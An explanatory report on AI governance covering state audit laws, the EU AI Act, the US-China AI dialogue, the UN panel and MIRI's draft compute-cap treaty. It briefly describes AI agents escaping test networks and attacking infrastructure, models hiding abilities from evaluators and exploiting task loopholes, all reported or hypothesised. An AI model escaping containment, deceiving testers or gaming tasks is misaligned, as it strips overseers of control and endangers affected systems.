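California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version in which a state commission would have published its own safety standards. The final law leaves standards to working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework "voluntary".

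The law gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that the system was audited to a recognised standard, though this does not settle the case. A developer worried about lawsuits might think an audit worth paying for.

AB 1405 is stricter. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or conduct an audit needed to comply with state law. They may not audit a control they designed or hold a financial interest that would impair their judgment. They must also list anything within the audit's scope that they failed to assess, which partly answers Avani Desai's complaint about audits with a narrow scope. However, the list goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to show customers the report.

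Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Setting up supervision first makes some sense, since audits may be worthless if a state requires them before it has good auditors. It also means that California will spend more than two years preparing to supervise audits that few of its laws yet require.

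### The European Commission can restrict a model

Of the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

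The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The 200-billion-parameter model from the first section, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, would therefore be subject to these duties in Europe but not covered by any of the American texts described here. Its provider would have to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

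The Commission can act in four ways, usually through its AI Office:

1. It can ask for documents and information, such as test results. An incorrect or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.
2. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand technical access, including to source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a risk.
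3. It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.
4. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses access.

The maximum fine is whichever is larger, €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

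0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the fixed sum matters only for smaller companies. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so an actual fine could be much lower than the maximum. A fine of €600 million would equal eleven days of that company's turnover. In Illinois or New York, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

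By early December 2026, no fine or market restriction on a model provider under these powers appears to have become public, though the Commission may have sent requests for information privately. In the United States, no penalty under California's SB 53 seems to have been announced, and New York's duties and the first of Illinois's do not begin until January 2027.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model applies only to models that providers have put on the European market. A California laboratory that kept its most advanced system for its own researchers would probably be outside the Commission's reach, at least until it wanted to sell something built on that system in Europe. The threat of losing European customers might still influence the laboratory's behavior before then.

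Britain has no comparable statute. Its regulators each deal with AI in their own field, such as data protection or medicines, so none is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model used in all of them. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI.

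### Which of these texts deal with superintelligence?

Of these texts, only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is meant to address superintelligence specifically, and it has not passed. The Illinois and New York laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act would cover a superintelligent system only through their rules on frontier or general-purpose models, which assume that a very capable system will need a great deal of compute. None of these laws imposes a duty that begins when a system approaches or exceeds human ability. California's two September laws regulate auditors of AI in general.

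The assumption about compute could fail if training became much more efficient. The American revenue threshold is a more immediate problem. When Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024, it said it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A laboratory that kept to such a plan could use far more than 10²⁶ operations and, if neither it nor its affiliates had revenue, Illinois would not require an audit. It would still have to report critical incidents. Legislators chose the revenue test to spare start-ups paperwork, which is reasonable, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a rich investor can pay for the chips before the company has any customers.

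### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

In Illinois, as under the accord, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. But the auditor still needs the developer's goodwill to have its contract renewed the next year. Because there are only a handful of large frontier developers to audit, losing one client could cost a specialist firm a large part of its income.

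Defenders of the audit requirement can point out that the lead auditor must sign a certification of the results and describe the methods, and that most of this becomes public. If a model later causes a disaster that a competent auditor would have foreseen, the public will know who approved the controls. Concern for their reputation does restrain auditors, but it did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts.

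California's register has a supervisor who can expel auditors, which Illinois lacks, but it also has weaknesses. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text forbids job negotiations only during the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession. The register also opens a year after Illinois's audits begin and seems to concern audits under California law, so an auditor hired only for Illinois probably does not need to join it.

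Having the state assign the auditors would be a better remedy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. The developer would still pay for the audit but could no longer drop an auditor for being strict. The state would still need enough qualified auditors who have not worked for the developer.

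### Cost and state capacity

The price of an audit is a weak objection for developers, because even $2 million would be at most 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company large enough to need one. The exposure of secrets is a more serious risk, because a model's weights may be worth billions of dollars. The on-site rules in Illinois reduce this risk, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare this year's records with last year's.

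The cost of supervising auditors could be a bigger problem. The agency that will run California's register estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that, but many small groups of technical specialists, who may be best able to spot a deceptive model, could not. The state can avoid this by paying part of the cost itself. The law seems to allow this, because it caps the fees at the cost of administration but doesn't require them to cover it.

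States may also lack staff who understand the reports they receive. A quarterly risk summary is of little use if its reader can't judge whether its reasoning is sound. New York's DIGIT announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. In Illinois the reports go to the emergency management agency, whose staff know more about natural disasters than about AI.

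New York says DIGIT can draw on the financial regulator's technology and cybersecurity experts, that more staff are coming, and that Binghamton will supply researchers. Illinois leaves most of the technical work to an outside auditor. These arrangements are reasonable for checking whether a company published what it promised, but much less convincing for deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities, which even specialist evaluators find hard. The Department of Energy would be better prepared, since its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets and run some of the world's fastest computers, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require it to do the work within its existing budget.

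### Should Washington override the states?

The remaining objection is that states should not impose these requirements at all. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", Mondaq reported. An order cannot repeal state laws. Overriding them with federal law (pre-emption) would require a statute from Congress or a court ruling that they conflict with existing federal law.

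The practical objection to state AI laws is that they create a patchwork, the word Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) use in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A developer must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and only Illinois requires an audit. If all fifty states passed such laws, a developer's safety staff could spend their time on paperwork. Another objection is that a few states would be setting rules for models used across the country.

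So far, the three states' laws share their main thresholds and much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate in all three states. A company can meet the strictest version of each rule by reporting within 72 hours everywhere and commissioning one audit. This adds some work, but hardly enough to make developers fall behind China.

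A good federal law would still be better. Federal agencies can run classified tests and share intelligence, and their rules would cover a laboratory that avoided all three states. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI said it would prefer independent assessments to be required at the federal level, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction. Illinois officials can accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime in place of the state's own, but only if the federal regime also includes independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That condition keeps the audit requirement in place if Congress passes a weaker law that leaves state law standing, but not if Congress expressly overrides the states without requiring an audit.

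## Talks between states: the US-China dialogue, China's proposed organisation and the United Nations

A US federal law could not give inspectors access to laboratories in China. That would take an agreement between governments. So far the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed only to talk regularly and to warn each other when something goes wrong. They announced both steps at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China has separately proposed a new international organisation, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI.

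### From a failed meeting to a joint announcement

The first formal US-China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

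The two presidents nevertheless reached an understanding in Peru that November. The newspaper describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House statement at the time was narrower. It said humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in everything before that decision.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the dialogue until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model highly capable of breaking into computer systems, worried both governments. Officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing in May.

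In September, the two governments announced a new forum in nearly identical paragraphs, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the countries would use it to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both announced a channel for incidents, which the US text called "SI incidents" and the Chinese text "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

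The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese paragraph kept "AI". The difference probably doesn't affect what the talks cover, since the American term now means AI in general. But someone who read only the American text could easily think the two countries had set up a hotline about superintelligence.

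The leaders' remarks differed more than the documents did. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### Did the November exchange take place?

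Both texts use the word "next" because China counts an earlier conversation as the first. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that officials held this first dialogue in September during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

Including AI in the trade talks gives it regular meetings and the involvement of senior leaders, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the discussion of safety. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chip restrictions had derailed the talks in 2024.

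There is little sign that the November exchange happened. When a reporter asked for a date on 8 October, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman referred him to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have published a result or confirmed that officials met.

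The two sides may have met privately, or the meeting may have been delayed. The White House could argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November was the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi plan to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

One substantive claim came out of Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, because an air-defence gun that fires at an incoming drone without human involvement would break the first but might be allowed under the second.

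VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no rule for armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the agreement rests on Bessent's recollection of a conversation, and the Chinese government could remember it differently.

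### How an incident channel could work

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the September texts do not define an incident and that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Experts interviewed by VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* have described how it might work. Suppose an American developer is testing an agent at night, and the agent gets out of the test network and into the computers that schedule cranes at a Chinese port.

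1. The developer notices and tells its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American state laws send such reports to state offices, so somebody would have to pass them on.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, which has already happened here. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would probably mean waiting to see whether the cranes stop.
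3. Technical staff send a warning with the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agent used and whether the developer has shut it down.
4. Chinese staff compare those details with the port's own records. If they match, the port can block the traffic, and Beijing has some reason to believe the explanation.
5. If the agent had reached something like nuclear command and control, the message should go quickly to both leaders, according to Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings.

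The main benefit comes at the fourth step. Without a warning, the port's engineers would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably take it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche's point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that wrongly believes it is under attack may retaliate, and that could do far more damage than the agent did.

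### Why a warning is not an inspection

The sender would decide what to disclose through the channel, and the recipient would learn only that. In the port case, China could not demand the developer's records, question its engineers or test the model. Matching network addresses would confirm where the intrusion came from but not why it happened, so a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Silence would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that there had been no incident, that the developer had missed one or that officials had decided not to mention it.

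The sender also has reasons to hold back. It is embarrassing for a government to tell a rival that its country's best model has broken into the rival's port, and explaining how the agent got in may reveal a weakness that nobody has repaired yet. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how both sides protect sensitive information. The channel also depends on the receiver answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two defence ministries already had a telephone line.

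The larger limitation is that a warning comes after a failure, whereas an inspector can look for a fault before a model leaves the laboratory. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, a quick warning might let the other country disconnect its power stations from outside networks, but it would not restore control.

Bessent's plans went a little beyond warnings. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government could describe how it tests for hacking skill without handing over a model or its test results. Similar testing methods would leave the two countries less to argue about if they later wanted a common standard. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes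 that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system, which would at least bring the talks to the stage when oversight can still prevent harm.

Expectations on the American side are low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

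### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed a more ambitious, though not stricter, institution called the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and discussed the idea with representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, Germany, South Korea and South Africa.

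The organisation's three main functions would be to promote joint research and the practical use of AI, help developing countries acquire the technology and the skills to use it, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. Chinese officials did not propose inspectors, limits on model training or penalties. A regulator in Kenya might get cheap models, training for its staff and a say in setting standards, but no right to find out what a laboratory in Shanghai or San Francisco was building.

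Xi repeated the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in the autumn of 2025. The organisation then had no agreed charter and no members, since attending a discussion does not commit a country to joining. Preparations may have advanced in 2026. Any charter would have to settle who appoints and pays the staff, because an organisation that depended on its host for both would have little credibility in checking Chinese developers.

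The United States seems unlikely to join the organisation. Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. Without the United States, the organisation could still do worthwhile work by sharing useful tools and skills with countries that lack them, but many of the most capable models would be outside its authority even if its members later gave it inspectors.

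### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations already has a functioning body with a limited task, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the proposed list of members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it.

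The panel is meant to bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report. Under the resolution, the report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters, so an agreement about AI in weapons would be outside its remit. The panel released its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026.

No developer can dismiss the panel's members, which makes them more independent than the auditors under the White House Accord or the Illinois law. But the members have no right to enter a laboratory, see internal records or test a model before release. They summarise research by others, and companies decide what to publish about their own systems. If a developer found in March that its newest model deceived its testers and did not disclose the result, the panel could not include it in its July report.

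A yearly report is also slow for this subject, because at the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete more than triples between reports. The members can make statements in the meantime, and in September they warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, so he had a reason to highlight the gloomier remarks of that week.

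### What leaders asked for in September 2026

The General Assembly's main week opened on 21 September with the panel's warning. Aguirre reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that day in declaring that AI must remain under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against autonomous weapons. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

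A declaration by 22 of the UN's 193 members is not binding, and neither the United States nor China led it. Almost any government can also endorse the phrase "human control". Xi and Bessent both use it, but they could disagree completely about whether an engineer who approves an AI system's decisions in batches is exercising control.

On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the summer's attack. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Executives rarely ask the Council for more rules in their own industry. Common testing standards may still be a good idea even though they would suit large companies that already have testing teams.

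The Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any UN body. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose duties on every member state, as it did in 2004 when it required all countries to have laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could in principle require every country to make its AI companies report serious incidents, which would supply the first step of the US-China channel and extend it to all countries. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Kratsios had used the same briefing to oppose new international structures.

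Aguirre was dissatisfied with the week for a different reason. He wants each country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt recursive self-improvement and exclude from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. A country can exclude companies without waiting for the Council. But a small country that shut out a leading model would lose a useful product and hardly change the developer's plans, unless many others joined it.

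### The UN is absent where companies build the models

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that these efforts address how AI is used when they should address how it is developed. In his view, the UN treats AI as something that countries receive, so it writes ethical guidelines, monitors social effects and directs AI towards development goals. It has no staff who can examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

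His best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it again. People in other countries were affected too, but their governments had no part in either decision.

Accascina proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing assets such as the organisation's computing centre. AI companies already let British and American government institutes test their models under voluntary agreements, and he would invite the companies to offer the UN the same terms. He thinks they would accept, because a certificate trusted in 193 countries is worth more than one trusted in two. He also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as proof that rival powers can come to accept outside inspectors.

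His description of the gap is accurate, and the events of September hardly changed it, since the Security Council heard only what three executives chose to tell it. His remedy is less convincing. A company might like the certificate, but its government could forbid the visit, and Trump's speech suggests that the US government would. UN staff come from many countries, including rivals, so officials in both Washington and Beijing would worry about giving them access to the parameters of a model that can break into protected networks. The unit might therefore get only the public version, with its safeguards on. Even that would be an improvement for a government with no testing institute of its own.

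The usual reply is that inspection comes after countries share an understanding of the danger and their officials know one another. The panel and the dialogue are meant to provide both. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. McGuire also sees some value in the dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

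The ozone treaties give this reply some support. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer mostly committed countries to research and sharing information, and two years later they agreed in Montreal to binding cuts in the chemicals that damage it. But scientists had found the ozone hole in the meantime, few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. Climate change is a less encouraging example, because the UN's climate panel has assessed the evidence since 1988 and global emissions are higher now than they were then. A shared understanding of a danger doesn't produce an agreement when stopping is expensive and each country hopes that another will go first, which is roughly the position with AI.

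The reply also depends on there being enough time. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years can't be content with a yearly report and an incident channel with no named staff. Yet demanding inspectors immediately won't produce them while both governments with the most advanced laboratories have reasons to refuse. The objection is therefore right that inspectors are missing, but the reply is probably right that smaller steps should come first. Those steps should be judged by whether they prepare for the later ones.

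The Cold War talks on nuclear testing are an example of useful preparation. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how one country could detect another's nuclear explosions. They designed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land. Governments never built the network and could not agree on inspections for underground tests. But in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could largely monitor from outside the other's territory.

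Those scientists studied how to check an agreement, whereas the UN panel's mandate is to assess what AI can do and how it affects societies. Bessent and He could now ask their own engineers how to check an agreement, for example how China could tell that an American data centre was not training a forbidden model. The engineers could start work before either government admitted an inspector or even agreed that anything should be forbidden.

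## A draft treaty to halt training above set limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty setting out what the two governments might one day forbid, in fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who wrote it, work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

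No government appears to have taken up the draft treaty, and the authors call its numbers their best guesses. MIRI's earlier sketch, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that people including members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI which laws would help. Before either draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

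### What members could not train

Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. They would also have to stop work that "materially advance[s]" towards it, because nobody knows which step would be the last safe one.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the definition is of little use for enforcement. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model above its set limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, developers would have to check their training against those limits.

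| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| A new model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

In the draft treaty, 10²² is the Monitored Threshold and 10²⁴ is the Strict Threshold. Older models have a separate limit because companies have already published the weights of many powerful ones. Nobody can recall those files, but a large retraining still needs a lot of chips.

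Running a finished model is not training, so people could go on using the chatbots they have.

### How long 1,000 chips would take

A developer or an inspector can work out how quickly a given set of chips would reach a threshold:

training compute in FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that some developers use for training. With 1,000 of them at 50 per cent utilisation, the time to the Strict Threshold is:

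10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days

The H100 is half as fast in the more precise 16-bit format, so the same job takes a little over three weeks. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would finish it in under three hours, while sixteen H100s would need two years.

The limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. These are four and five times the limit, and would take about 47 and 58 days on the same 1,000 chips. Both companies released these models for free download in 2025, so the treaty would forbid new training on the scale of models that are already public.

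The limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. Those laws make a developer test, report or pay for an audit, but this treaty would make it stop training. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. MIRI doesn't think those models are dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is set below them to leave a margin, partly for the better training methods that researchers will find before any treaty takes effect.

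### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. The Council would need its members' agreement to appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, set the budget or approve short-notice inspections. The technical body would keep the records, track chips, propose new limits and test models trained within the permitted range. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

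The veto applies to individual projects. A university in Texas or Hangzhou that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on its premises. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the work if it saw something alarming.

Because decisions require consensus between the two countries and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain, China could apparently block an inspection in China, and the United States could block a finding that it had cheated. The other side could learn something from a refusal and would still have its own intelligence services, but the formal procedure is weakest where the draft anticipates the most distrust.

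Other countries could join but would have little say. The Council could amend the treaty on its own, though it might consult them first. Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, could not easily sign a treaty with Beijing. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which it accepts the rules without being a party.

### Chips and research

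Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a facility declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A company could keep its large data center and the chips in it, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a shared building and use it remotely. Article V gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster. The paper's timetable allows two years for the smallest ones, which seems more realistic.

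Monitoring would begin at the chip factory. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's approval even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft treaty would require members to restrict research on more powerful or cheaper training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Its technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it could review, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

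### Penalties, outsiders and leaving

Each member would write and enforce the penalties for its own researchers and companies. A country itself accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, these "Protective Actions" would be allowed only as a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to state its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone.

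These measures apply even to countries that never signed the treaty. Members agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a non-member is not bound by that agreement and would presumably treat the strike as an act of war.

The director-general could tighten a training limit overnight, but the change would need the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days. Review conferences would meet every three years. The treaty has no end date, and according to the paper, the halt could last decades. The paper suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully.

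A member could leave on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and even after leaving it would remain subject to Protective Actions.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for all this has six steps.

1. *Companies could build superintelligence soon.* The authors point to five years of very fast progress, and to the chance that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up.
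2. *Nobody knows how to make such a system safe.* Engineers cannot write a goal into a model's weights. Today's models still give in to users who trick them, and still exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers have tried hard to prevent both.
3. *A superintelligence with the wrong aims could permanently remove people from power, and probably kill them.* The authors consider even a 10 per cent chance of this unacceptable.
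4. *Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will be the dangerous one.* A halt therefore has to come well before the danger.
5. *Everyone has to stop.* If only American companies stopped, the authors estimate that a Chinese one would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, somebody else would get there in perhaps a couple of years.
6. *Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, and computing power is far easier to limit.* AI chips are expensive and specialised, Nvidia designs most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced.

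Lawmakers might prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute can serve as a proxy because more compute generally means better performance, though with occasional surprising jumps.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book into separate claims, which helps to locate the disagreements. It splits the first step in two: that AI ability keeps growing with compute and data, and that no barrier stops present methods short of superintelligence. A person can accept that building superintelligence would be a catastrophe but doubt that governments should close down frontier development now by treaty, and the paper treats these as separate claims too.

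The second step looks plausible to me as far as it goes, but its evidence is mixed.

A model that gives in to a trick is obeying the wrong person, not pursuing its own aims. Exploiting loopholes is closer to that feared problem, because the model does something its developer plainly did not want.

The 10 per cent figure is contested too. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Even a high risk isn't quite enough to justify the treaty, which also has to reduce danger overall. If it cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 and added a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, it would be easy to justify. If the original risk of extinction were half a per cent,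 the added risk of war could outweigh the gain.

### Better algorithms would erode the limits

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier paper on checking such agreements, illustrates the effect with a job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

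Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, would need twenty years to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how long they would need to match that model after three more years of progress at each of three rates.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Compute needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 years |
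| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 5 weeks |

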